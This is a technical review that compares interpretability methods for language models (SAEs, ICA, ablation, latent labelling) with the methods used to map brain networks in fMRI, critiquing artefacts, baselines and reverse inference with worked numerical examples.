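Two latents can also rarely be active together because of feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs that fit both. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for dogs. Every mention of a dog is also a mention of an animal, so one would expect both latents to be active. But the SAE's training favours using few active latents, and the SAE can use one fewer by including the animal direction in the dictionary entry for dogs. The animal latent then activates for cats and horses but not for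 dogs.

If 2% of tokens concern animals and 0.2% concern dogs, the correlations are

| | Animal latent active | Both active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 2.0% of tokens | 0.2% of tokens | 0.31 |
| With full absorption | 1.8% of tokens | never | −0.006 |

After absorption, the two latents are never active together in a million tokens, although we would expect 36 coincidences by chance. The model represents every dog as an animal, but a researcher might conclude from this result that it treats "dog" and "animal" as competing ideas.

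There are two ways to check for this. The dog latent's dictionary direction should have a clearly positive similarity to the animal latent's direction, since it includes part of that direction. And a classifier trained to recognise animals from the model's own activations should still respond to dogs. If both are true, the SAE has produced the opposition.

### Opposition hidden or invented by components

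Token-wise ICA can't find anticorrelated components, because whitening forces their time courses to be uncorrelated. Real opposition has to appear inside a component instead. If one group of units is active exactly when another is quiet, both will belong to the same component, one with positive weights and the other with negative weights. Reversing the whole component swaps the signs, but the two groups' signs remain opposite. A researcher who keeps only the positive weights, or ignores signs, would miss the opposition.

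Spatial ICA allows the time courses of different components to be correlated, but the sign of each component is arbitrary. Reversing one component changes a correlation of 0.5 to −0.5. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing each component's sign, such as making its largest weight positive. This rule works for voxels, but not for units whose own signs are arbitrary.

PCA can also create apparent opposition. When all units share a strong signal, the first principal component often has positive weights everywhere. Every later component must be perpendicular to it, so it must have both positive and negative weights. In the earlier example of two mixed sources, the second PCA combination gave the two units opposite signs, although each source raised the activity of both. If two networks appear opposed in the second component, the opposition may therefore be a by-product of the first.

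### How to recognise real opposition in a model

Murphy and Fox describe the practice of repeating an analysis with and without global signal regression. In a model, one can similarly calculate the correlations before and after subtracting the mean over units. If two groups are opposed only after the subtraction, they may both rise and fall with the text, but to different degrees. Brain researchers can't easily tell which part of the global signal is noise, but in a model one can look up the tokens where the mean over units is highest and check whether they are just first tokens, very common words or tokens with massive activations.

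A null model can show how much opposition the analysis itself creates. The earlier null model shifted each unit's column by a different number of tokens. If the analysis subtracts the mean over units, the shift has to come first, so that the shifted data are subject to the same constraint. It is also better to shift all the units in a group by the same number of tokens, because shifting them separately would break up the groups and reduce the forced correlation between them to almost nothing. With three independent groups of equal size and variance, this null model should give a correlation of about −0.5 between any two groups, so a value of −0.55 in the real data would be unremarkable.

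Neither test can show that one group acts on another. To show that, a researcher has to change one group's activity and measure the effect on the other, which must be in a later layer because neurons in the same MLP layer aren't connected. If group A suppresses group B, weakening A should make B more active on the same text.

In a model with LayerNorm, weakening A also changes the average and standard deviation of the whole vector, which slightly changes the value the next block reads for every other unit. This effect is real, because later layers use the changed values, but it isn't specific to A and B. The control is to weaken a random group enough to change the average and standard deviation by the same amounts as weakening A did. If B rises just as much, normalisation is enough to explain the rise.

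## Whether groups found without a task have a function

A group of voxels or units can reappear in every recording, remain after corrections for movement or massive activations, and still have no function as a group. Two tests can show whether it has one. First, a map made without a task should predict which voxels or units become active during a task. Second, disturbing the group should change the behaviour that the map links to it much more than it changes other behaviour.

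The second test needs at least two groups and two tasks. Let D(A,1) be the loss of accuracy on task 1 when group A stops working. A simple measure of specificity is

S = [D(A,1) − D(A,2)] − [D(B,1) − D(B,2)]

Here are two invented outcomes, with losses in percentage points:

| | A off, task 1 | A off, task 2 | B off, task 1 | B off, task 2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
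| Specific functions | 30 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 56 |

In the first row, group A is clearly important, but nothing suggests that it has a specific function. Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the second row a double dissociation, and have long used it to argue that two brain regions have different functions.

### Resting networks and the results of task studies

*Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest* (Smith, Fox and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known comparison of resting and task maps. Its task data came from BrainMap, a database covering more than 1,600 published papers and 29,671 participants. BrainMap lists only the coordinates where activity peaked, so Smith and colleagues rebuilt a rough image for each of 7,342 task comparisons by placing a blob at every peak. They then ran ICA on these images and got 20 components, each a set of regions that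 tend to become active in the same experiments. A separate ICA of resting scans from 36 people gave the 20 components mentioned earlier, ten of which clearly matched components from the task data.

The correlation between matching maps averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, so a typical pair shared about 28% of its variance. BrainMap also records what each experiment was about. The sensorimotor component was strongest in experiments on movement and touch, and the auditory component in experiments on speech and hearing. The default mode network appeared mainly because some studies report where activity fell.

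When Smith and colleagues raised the number of components to 70, the networks split in much the same way in both datasets. The sensorimotor network, for example, split into left and right halves in both the resting and task data. This agreement is more persuasive than the ten matches, because an artefact in the resting scans would be unlikely to produce the same divisions as thousands of task results. *Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence and Novel Findings* reproduced the main result with complete activation images from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans.

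Smith and colleagues concluded that the brain's full repertoire of networks is continuously active at rest. Their data support a weaker claim, because by their own count the match covers "at least two-thirds" of the components that were not artefacts. *The extrinsic and intrinsic functional architectures of the human brain* found that patterns at rest and during tasks were closely related in the default mode network and in regions that tasks usually activate, but not in the primary sensory and motor areas or in the structures beneath the cortex. The motor result is surprising because resting-state mapping began in the motor cortex, but Biswal compared the resting map with one simple movement, whereas this study used broad task contrasts. *Task-dependent recruitment of intrinsic brain networks reflects normative variance in cognition* found that the motor network became more active, as expected,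 when people did the simple task of tapping their fingers.

*Intrinsic and Task-Evoked Network Architectures of the Human Brain* (2014), by Michael Cole and others, compared correlations in brain activity at rest with correlations during tasks, rather than with task activation. The network pattern present across dozens of tasks was highly similar to the one at rest. This shows that resting networks persist during tasks, but it is weaker evidence about function than Smith and colleagues' result. If the resting fluctuations simply continue during a task, the two patterns will look alike whatever the networks do.

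Two tasks that activate the same brain regions need not produce the same correlations between those regions. Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, which compared activation and correlation in a large sample of healthy people.

### Predicting one person's task activity

People who do the same task differ in where and how strongly their brains respond. In 2016 Ido Tavor and colleagues tried to predict these differences from scans made without a task. In simplified form, the prediction for person i at voxel v is

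ŷᵢ(v) = Σₖ wₖMᵢₖ(v)

where Mᵢₖ is that person's own version of resting component k. The researchers learn the weights wₖ from other people who did the task, then apply them to someone whose task scan the model has not used. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the predictions succeeded for 46 of 47 tasks. The exception was a gambling task that involves regions beneath the cortex, where the match between rest and task is also weak in group data. The 47 "tasks" are really comparisons between conditions, drawn from seven tasks, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

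A high correlation between predicted and real maps can be misleading, because most people's maps resemble the group average. If the average accounts for 80% of the variance in everyone's map, predicting that average for everyone gives a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 without using any resting data. *Jumping over baselines with new methods to predict activation maps* (2021) found that earlier studies in this area had not been evaluated against robust baselines. The method it proposed worked best outside the primary sensory regions, according to a figure for 100 test subjects from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Predicting Task Activations from Resting State fMRI*.

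Zheng, Farahibozorg and colleagues (2022) report in *Accurate predictions of individual differences in task-evoked brain activity from resting-state fMRI* that more recent predictions are about as accurate as scanning the person again during the same task. The repeat scan is noisy too, so a prediction can match its accuracy without being perfect. Suppose two task scans of one person correlate at 0.64. Each scan then correlates with the person's true map at √0.64 = 0.8. A prediction that also correlates with a real scan at 0.64 must correlate with the true map at 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the same as one scan.

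Maps of a person's brain at rest predict their task maps reasonably well, at least in the cortex. But the person's anatomy could shape both maps, so accurate prediction can't show that a network found at rest is necessary for the task.

### Damage and stimulation in the brain

Strokes provide some of the missing evidence. Siegel and colleagues (2016), in *Disruptions of network connectivity predict impairment in multiple behavioral domains after stroke*, scanned 132 stroke patients at rest and tested them in six areas of behaviour. Problems with visual and verbal memory were easier to predict from resting correlations than from the location of the damage. Location was the better predictor for vision and movement, and both worked well for attention and language. Memory therefore seems to depend more on intact relations between distant regions, whereas movement problems depend mainly on which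 tissue the stroke destroyed. The study can't rule out that some patients' connectivity changed because they behaved differently after the stroke.

Electrical stimulation is closer to an experiment, because the doctor decides when it happens. In *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Human Cingulate Gyrus*, Parvizi and colleagues (2013) stimulated a site in the middle of the brain's frontal half in two patients with implanted electrodes. Both described expecting a challenge and feeling determined to overcome it. Resting scans showed that the site lay at the core of a network that includes the front of the insula. The study had only two patients, though, and stimulating one site doesn't show that the rest of the network took part.

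#### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Sometimes the same symptom follows from damage in quite different places. Lesion network mapping tries to explain this by asking whether those places belong to one network. Researchers take the site of each patient's damage, find the regions that correlate with it in resting scans of healthy people, and look for what the patients' maps have in common. If they average the maps, the result is

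m = Σᵥ pᵥCᵥ

Here Cᵥ is the seed map of voxel v, and pᵥ is the share of all the damage that falls on that voxel.

Suppose the damage is spread evenly over all N voxels, and the seed maps contain covariances. The result at voxel j is then

mⱼ = (1/N) Σᵥ Cov(Sᵥ, Sⱼ) = Cov(g, Sⱼ)

where g is the global signal. The map shows how closely each voxel follows the brain's average and contains nothing about the symptom.

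The averaging blurs differences even though real damage is spread unevenly. In a hypothetical brain with three networks, the correlation is 1 within each network and 0.5 between them. Half the damage behind symptom A falls in network 1, and a quarter falls in each of the others. For symptom B, half falls in network 2.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for symptom A | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
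| Map for symptom B | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| A minus B | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

Damage is twice as common in one network as in either of the others, but the map is only 1.2 times as strong there. With a threshold of 0.6, both symptoms would appear to involve the same three networks.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They argue that the method mostly returns general properties of the healthy connectivity data, so maps for many different disorders look alike. Users of the method can reply that a careful study also compares damage that causes a symptom with damage that doesn't. The last row of the table supports this reply in principle, since subtracting one map from the other removes what both share. But the row also shows that a map made without this comparison is poor evidence for a symptom's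 network. The criticism doesn't apply to Siegel and colleagues' study, which used the patients' own scans.

A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a language model. They could find the units whose removal harms a task, average those units' correlation maps, and end up with the units that follow the model's strongest shared signal.

### Switching off ICA groups in language models

Switching off a group of units is far easier than studying strokes. Liu, Gao and colleagues did this with the groups that ICA had found in MLP outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each of eight standard language tests, then switched off the units in ten groups, which by their count made up less than 2% of all units. They compared the result with switching off a random 15%. All the scores are accuracies except the last, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

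| Test | Intact | Random 15% off | Ten groups off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable?) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
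| AG News (what is an article about?) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD (answer a question from a passage) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The groups contain units that matter more than most. Switching them off reduced accuracy on film reviews almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Liu, Gao and colleagues also switched off the ten AG News groups one at a time. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 70% for four of the groups, but stayed at 84% or 85% for the other six. The size of the group made little difference. Switching off a group of 15 units reduced accuracy to 68%, while switching off the largest group, with 72 units, left it at 85%.

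The larger models lost most of their accuracy. Switching off ten groups in Qwen2.5-3B reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tests and close to zero on the other two. Guessing would score far higher, since some of these questions have only two possible answers, so Qwen had evidently stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3-6B also scored near zero on most tests.

For example, ChatGLM could still write a fluent summary of a news article with a random 15% of its units turned off. Liu, Gao and colleagues then turned off ten groups one at a time, each containing between 761 and 4,016 of the model's 114,688 units. The summary stayed mostly readable in two cases, including the one with the largest group off. In another, it was garbled but still about the article. In the other seven, the model repeated "12,000,000" over and over, wrote a few disconnected words or produced nothing.

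#### Whether a few extreme units explain the damage

The random units were not matched to the ICA groups for activation size, so massive activations could also explain the harm. ICA easily picks out units with massive activations, and zeroing just a few of them can severely damage a model, as it did Llama-2-7B. If the harm came from three particular units, a random 15% of units would include none of them with a probability of 0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

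The sizes of the AG News groups also suggest that very few units are responsible for the harm. The ten groups have 366 members in total, but in another table Liu, Gao and colleagues report that ten AG News groups contain only 86 different units. If these are the same ten groups, an average unit belongs to about four of them. The largest group would include 72 of the 86 units, and removing it did almost no harm. Each of the four groups whose removal did harm must then contain at least one of the other 14 units, and the harm must depend on those units. It would be easy to check whether they have massive activations.

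A better control would use random groups with the same number of units in each layer as the group being tested, and similar activation sizes. Fixing each unit at its average activation for that token position, instead of switching it off, would also keep any massive activations largely in place.

Even with a perfect control, these experiments couldn't show that the groups have a specific function. The number of units in the ten groups differs from test to test, which suggests that Liu, Gao and colleagues ran ICA separately on each test's text. If so, the groups weren't found in a fully task-free recording, and each set was tested only on the task it came from. Applying all eight sets to all eight tests would give an eight-by-eight table of losses, which is enough to calculate S. If the news groups caused as large a loss on film reviews as on news, their function would be general.

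### Keeping only the groups

Liu, Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse, switching off all the MLP outputs except those in the groups. With only the 86 units from ten groups left, GPT-2 reached 0.68 on AG News. With 1,281 units from 256 groups, about 14% of the total, it matched the intact model's 0.86. They conclude that about a tenth of the units is enough for acceptable performance. However, they left attention intact and did not compare the groups with an equally large random set of units.

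Some of the preserved scores may also mean very little. Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 0.6913 on CoLA with 64, 128, 256 and 512 groups. About 69% of the sentences in this test are acceptable, so a model can get this score by calling every sentence acceptable. On AG News, Qwen scored 0.006 with 7,423 units kept and 0.728 with 10,274. This jump fits better with a few units being indispensable than with each group adding a little.

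Pruning is a practical version of the same idea. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* applied spatial ICA to each layer separately, looked for 128 networks in every batch of 40 texts, and kept any unit that belonged to at least one network. Of the four existing pruning methods used for comparison, the closest competitor was FLAP, which removes units whose activity fluctuates little. The table gives perplexity for both methods with a correction added after pruning.

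| Model and share removed | Intact | ICA networks | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 11.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 20% | 11.6 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, 30% | 11.3 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 30% | 11.6 | 25.5 | 23.9 |

The ICA method was slightly better with 20% of the model removed and worse with 30% removed. Both methods did much better than the other three in these four comparisons. Again, the study has no baseline of randomly chosen units.

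Good pruning results can show that ICA finds useful units, but not that it groups them into functional modules. The method combines all the networks into a single list of units to keep, so shuffling units between networks at random would change neither the list nor the pruned model.

Liu, Ning and colleagues fingerprinted models by correlating the activity of each of the 64 networks in one model with that of each of the 64 in another. They used the highest of the 4,096 average correlations as the similarity score. Related models scored between 0.46 and almost 1, and unrelated ones between 0.17 and 0.38. The baseline, REEF, compares the models' activations as a whole. It gave the unrelated ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B a similarity of 0.91, but gave Vicuna and a heavily pruned copy of it only 0.001. The fingerprint did clearly better, scoring the unrelated pair 0.32 and the related pair 0.68.

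However, the gap between related and unrelated pairs is narrow, and the lowest related score is below the 0.5 that the researchers regard as strong. Unrelated models also score above chance, since the highest of 4,096 chance correlations would be only about 0.07 for ten passages of 300 independent tokens each. Models trained separately therefore share some signals, perhaps ones as simple as word frequency. A network's activity can identify a model family without contributing to behaviour, so this study provides evidence about stability but does not show whether the networks have a function.

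### Maps of language models made with a task

Other researchers have mapped models in the older way, with a task and a control condition. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) used the block design of early fMRI. The researchers gave Galactica-125M, a small model trained on scientific text, ten prompts about one subject, such as palaeontology or pathology, alternating with eleven prompts about other things. The model wrote up to ten tokens after each prompt. The researchers recorded 259,744 values per token and fitted the same kind of on–off model as in the finger-tapping experiment.

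The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new prompts. For each subject, they defined a network as the values that were active in at least three of four runs, then tested it on the fifth. The network with the largest share of active values correctly identified the subject in all five cases. The networks for medical imaging and pathology overlapped most. Prompts made of random words produced no network.

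The repetition matters because the statistics in a single run are too optimistic. A run has at most 210 tokens, but they come from only 21 prompts, and tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. It is less clear what the networks represent. A value that responds to words like "fossil" would count as part of the palaeontology network even if the model used it for nothing else. Nencka and colleagues suggested that removing units might affect particular functions but didn't test this.

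In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied a language localizer to 18 models. A localizer is a short standard task that neuroscientists use to find the same functional region in different people. They selected the units that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Removing these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while removing random units did not. Similar localizers for reasoning and social understanding found specialised units in some models but not in others.

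Comparing sentences with made-up words gives some protection against massive activations, because the first token's extreme value is nearly the same for both and largely cancels out. The ICA groups lack this protection. Even with this comparison, damage to language is hard to tell apart from general damage in a language model, since almost every test consists of text. Units whose removal harms reasoning but spares language would be more convincing evidence.

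A third approach uses the brain as the reference. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, used scans of 59 people listening to a spoken story. They ran the story's text through BERT and three Llama models and summarised the units' activity as 64 typical patterns over time. They then used each pattern to predict activity throughout the brain, which linked the units that followed it to particular brain networks. One pattern in Llama 3, for example, went with higher activity in the language and salience networks and lower activity in part of the visual cortex. But because the models and the listeners received the same story, anything that varies with the story can create such a link. A group of units whose activity tracks how fast the speaker talks could match the auditory cortex without having a similar function.

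### Finetuning that shows up in unrelated text

The closest parallel to predicting a task from rest comes from research on finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether a model's activations on unrelated text reveal what its finetuning was about. They ran the original and the finetuned model on the same random text and averaged the difference over many texts x:

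δ = E[h′(x) − h(x)]

Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and finetuned models at one of the first few tokens. When the researchers added δ to the model's activations while it wrote, it produced text that resembled the finetuning data in format and general content. An AI agent with access to this information also identified the subject of the finetuning much better than agents that could only question the model.

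The finding held for models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It is similar to the arm-cast experiment, in which two weeks of disuse changed the resting correlations of the motor cortex. In both cases, recordings made without the matching task showed an effect of recent experience. Adding δ also changes behaviour in the expected direction, so the result bears on the second test too.

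This result gives less support to mapping a single model, because the method needs the original model for comparison and finds one direction instead of dividing the units into groups. A correlation map would also miss much of the effect. Computing a correlation subtracts each unit's average, so if finetuning adds the same amount to a unit at every token, no correlation changes. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because mixing ordinary training text into the finetuning data largely removed them. A model that acquired its abilities from a broad mix of text may have no such traces.

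### An experiment with both maps in one model

No published study appears to have tested a task-free map of a language model against a set of task maps from the same model. The experiment would need little beyond existing tools and an open model small enough to record in full.

A researcher would first build the task-free map by recording MLP neurons on a million tokens of general text, leaving out the tokens with massive activations, and subtracting the effects of position and word frequency. The researcher would also remove text that contains the tasks, since finding a group for arithmetic is no surprise if the corpus is full of arithmetic. They would then run ICA repeatedly on different text to get K components, and count only those that recur.

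Next, the researcher would make task maps for perhaps ten tasks, including arithmetic, translation and subject–verb agreement. Each needs a control with nearly the same words, for example correct sums against the same digits in random order. The question is then how much of each task map the components can reproduce. If t is a task map with one value per unit, and t̂ is the best weighted sum of the component maps, the measure is

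R² = 1 − ‖t − t̂‖²/‖t‖²

This test also needs a baseline, because K random maps of n units reproduce K/n of any task map on average. That is only 0.7% for 64 components and 9,216 units. But it is 100% for 768 components in a layer with 768 coordinates, as in the fullest version of ICA Lens, so the test would be meaningless there. Components from shifted data and from random tokens would be stricter baselines.

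For the second test, the researcher would write down in advance which component should matter most for each task. They would then fix each component's units at their average values and measure performance on all ten tasks, which gives a ten-by-ten table of losses. They would repeat the procedure with matched random groups. If the components have specific functions, the losses should be largest where a component is paired with its predicted task. Shuffling the predictions many times would show how often random pairings fit the losses equally well.

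| Does the map predict task activity? | Is the damage specific? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The groups are good candidates for functional modules. |
| Yes | No | The groups follow the content of the text, but the model doesn't depend on them separately for each task. |
| No | Yes | The groups matter for the tasks in a way that average activity doesn't show. |
| No | No | The map reflects the corpus, shared signals or the analysis. |

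In the second case, the model might also have backup units that take over when a group stops working. Removing several similar groups together would help check this.

The design could also include individual differences, as in Tavor and colleagues' work. A researcher could use 50 finetuned versions of one model, whose units match, unlike those of separately trained models. The researcher could learn the relation between the task-free and task maps in 40 versions, then predict the task maps of the other ten from their task-free maps. As with people, the predictions would have to be more accurate than the average task map of the first 40.

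## Naming a network: reverse inference and labels that do not hold

A decomposition gives every voxel or unit a weight in each component. Researchers then name the components, and this naming can go wrong in three ways. They may name an artefact as if it were a function. The "default network" that Zheng and colleagues described in Qwen models would be an example if its hubs turned out to be units with massive activations. They may give one pattern several names, so nobody notices that two studies have found the same thing. Or they may choose a name that is too narrow or too broad, such as "legal language" for a unit that responds only to the word "hereby".

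### Reasoning backwards from activity

Russell Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) criticised reverse inference, a common step in brain imaging. In an ordinary experiment, researchers ask people to remember something and find that a region becomes active. In reverse inference, they see that the region is active and conclude that the person must be remembering something. This would be safe only if nothing else activated the region, but most regions respond in many kinds of task.

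Bayes' rule gives the probability that the process is present when the region is active:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) P(process) / [P(active | process) P(process) + P(active | no process) P(no process)]

Suppose 20% of the studies in a database involve memory. A region is active in 70% of those studies and in 30% of the others. The probability that a study with activity in this region involves memory is

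0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38 ≈ 0.37

The activity is real evidence, since it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.37, but the study still probably doesn't involve memory. A memory experiment supplies only the 70%. The answer depends just as much on how often the region is active without the process, and on how common the process is:

| Region active without the process | If 20% of studies involve the process | If 50% do |
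|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The difference between the last two columns is a problem because the share of memory studies in a database depends on what researchers chose to study. If they ran more memory experiments, the inference would look stronger without any change in the brain. Nobody knows the right figure for a person resting in a scanner.

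Using several regions helps less when they tend to be active together, as the regions of a network do. If a second region had the same rates and responded independently, activity in both would raise the probability to 0.58. If the two regions were always active together, the second would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 0.37.

### "Task-negative"

Researchers called the default mode network "task-negative" because its activity falls during many demanding tasks. Demertzi and colleagues avoid this misleading term because it suggests that the network takes no active part in thinking. The network works with other networks during some tasks, and this cooperation seems to help people think flexibly. It also tends to become more active when people recall their own past, imagine the future or consider what someone else is thinking.

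The name was too broad because it generalised from tasks that direct attention outwards to all tasks. More experiments of the same type would only have made it seem better supported. To find the error, researchers needed tasks that increased the network's activity when the name implied they should reduce it.

### How far researchers agree on names

The naming survey by Uddin and colleagues used 93 images of brain networks and seven decoys. Of the 956 people who enrolled, 611 answered at least some of the questions and only 77 answered all of them. The best-recognised image of the somatomotor network got the same name from 97% of respondents, compared with 93% for the default network and 92% for the visual network.

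Agreement on other images was much lower. For one image, the most common answer was "salience network", given by just 22% of respondents. "Salience" was also the leading answer for eight of the 25 images with the least agreement, more than any other name, so some researchers may use it when they are unsure. These 25 images had 63 responses on average, compared with 93 for the 25 with the most agreement. If people skipped the images they couldn't name, the survey understates the disagreement. Reassuringly, no decoy got the same name from more than half of the respondents.

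Most names for the well-recognised networks referred to functions. Uddin and colleagues had favoured anatomical names in their draft taxonomy because a functional name may suit only some psychological contexts and can make the link between a brain region and a function seem closer than it is. An anatomical name avoids mistaken reverse inference, but only because it leaves out what the network does.

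### Measuring overlap with published maps

Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, compared 16 published atlases with 230 networks in total. One network in the frontal and parietal lobes is called "frontoparietal", "control" or "central executive", depending on the atlas. These names refer to much the same process, but another group of regions is called "language" in one atlas and "ventral attention" in another, which are different claims about its function. Conversely, four atlases use the name "salience" for networks in largely different places, so a review that pooled findings about "the salience network" could combine results about different parts of the brain.

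The toolbox lets researchers compare a new map with many atlases at once. It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (number of points in both maps) / (points in map 1 + points in map 2)

The value is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share nothing. The toolbox estimates how much overlap chance would produce by treating the cortex as a sphere and rotating one map to 1,000 random positions. This "spin test" keeps the map's size and shape, which matters because two large, smooth patches often overlap by accident. Because the test works only on the brain's surface, *Mapping Individualized Dual-Axis Network Topology in Focal Epilepsy* reports overlaps for structures beneath the cortex without testing their significance.

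A network's name can be right even when its Dice score is low, because the two maps being compared may divide the brain at different levels of detail. For example, if a network of 100 points lies entirely inside a network of 1,000, the score is only 200/1,100 ≈ 0.18.

Kong and colleagues applied the toolbox to task maps from 997 people. The map for a working-memory task overlapped significantly with frontoparietal networks in several atlases. The map for a task about other people's thoughts matched the network labelled "ventral attention" in one atlas and the networks labelled "language" and "context" in another. The researchers advise great caution in naming such a map and recommend comparing any new result with several atlases from independent laboratories.

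Overlap scores work well when one pattern has several names, because they compare locations instead of words, but they can't show that the original name was right. For example, the "auditory" network in one atlas overlaps significantly with a "somatomotor" network in Yeo and colleagues' 17-network atlas, possibly because of the blurring mentioned earlier. Naming a new map "somatomotor" because it matched that network would repeat any error in the original label.

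### How parts of a language model get their labels

To label an SAE latent, a researcher usually runs the model on a large body of text, finds the passages where the latent is most active, and describes what they have in common. The same method works for neurons and ICA components. SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand, so another language model often writes the descriptions. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) note in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* that most studies still describe latents through lists of top tokens, example prompts or written explanations.

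The strongest examples answer the wrong question. Suppose a latent's 15 strongest passages are all legal, and the researcher labels it "legal text". Invented counts for a million tokens could look like this:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Other text | 3,000 | 987,000 |

The latent is related to law, since it is active on 10% of legal tokens and 0.3% of others. But the label is too narrow, because three quarters of the latent's activity is outside legal text, and too broad, because 90% of legal tokens don't activate it. The 15 passages that activated it most strongly showed only that text is probably legal when the latent is extremely active, and extreme activations are a small part of its activity.

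Researchers therefore test labels on more text. In the original method, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be at each token. Two tests that need less compute are now common. In "detection", the language model reads passages and picks out those that should activate the latent. In "fuzzing", researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

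These tests are a clear improvement, but the way researchers choose the passages limits what a good score means. A typical detection test uses equal numbers of passages that activate the latent and passages that don't. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 90% of each, and the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Of the ordinary passages that fit the label, the share that activate the latent is

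0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

So a label with an accuracy of 0.90 can be wrong for 92% of the passages it seems to describe. This is the problem Poldrack described in reverse inference, except that here the test has set the base rate to 50%.

Choosing inactive passages at random also makes the test too easy. The label "legal text" would do well even if the latent responded only to indemnity clauses, because few random passages are about law. The test needs legal passages without indemnity clauses, which a researcher can get by choosing passages according to the label instead of the latent's activity. The second expert in the ICA Lens study did something similar by writing new pairs of sentences.

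### One unit with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned early about labels based on the strongest examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources and recorded a 768-number vector from the last layer for each sentence.

Among questions from Quora, unit 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it was most active for sentences about people taking things out of a pocket or bag. Each set of text suggested a clear but different label.

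Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random selection:

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for one unit (25 sets) | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% |
| Chosen at random (29 sets) | 14% |

Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The result for random directions is more important, because if the strongest examples for a random direction look just as meaningful as those for a unit, a clear pattern in the unit's examples is no evidence that the unit represents something.

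Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own extreme sentences.

Some patterns held across sources. In 27% of the word–unit pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activity increased. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both sources, compared with the roughly 6% expected by chance if the sources were unrelated.

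The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used one model and small samples, and researchers have since turned from single units to SAEs. Its main recommendation, to test a label on several bodies of text, still applies to any map made without a task, because the choice of text can change a group's name as easily as its correlations.

### Convincing labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE latents get convincing labels even when the model has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per coordinate of the layer, allowed 32 to be active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was used to label 100 latents from each SAE and to run the fuzzing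 test.

They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Same vector each time a token occurs? | Has the model learned anything? | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Yes | High |
| At the start of training | Yes | No | Often close to trained |
| All weights randomised | Yes | No | Often close to trained |
| All but the token vectors randomised | Yes | Only the token vectors | Often close to trained |
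| Trained, with a new random vector for every token | No | Yes | Near chance |

The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger models. The researchers also trained SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models and got similar results.

The last row of the table suggests why. A random network still represents the word "tasks" by the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a latent for it. The label "the word 'tasks'" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned to do.

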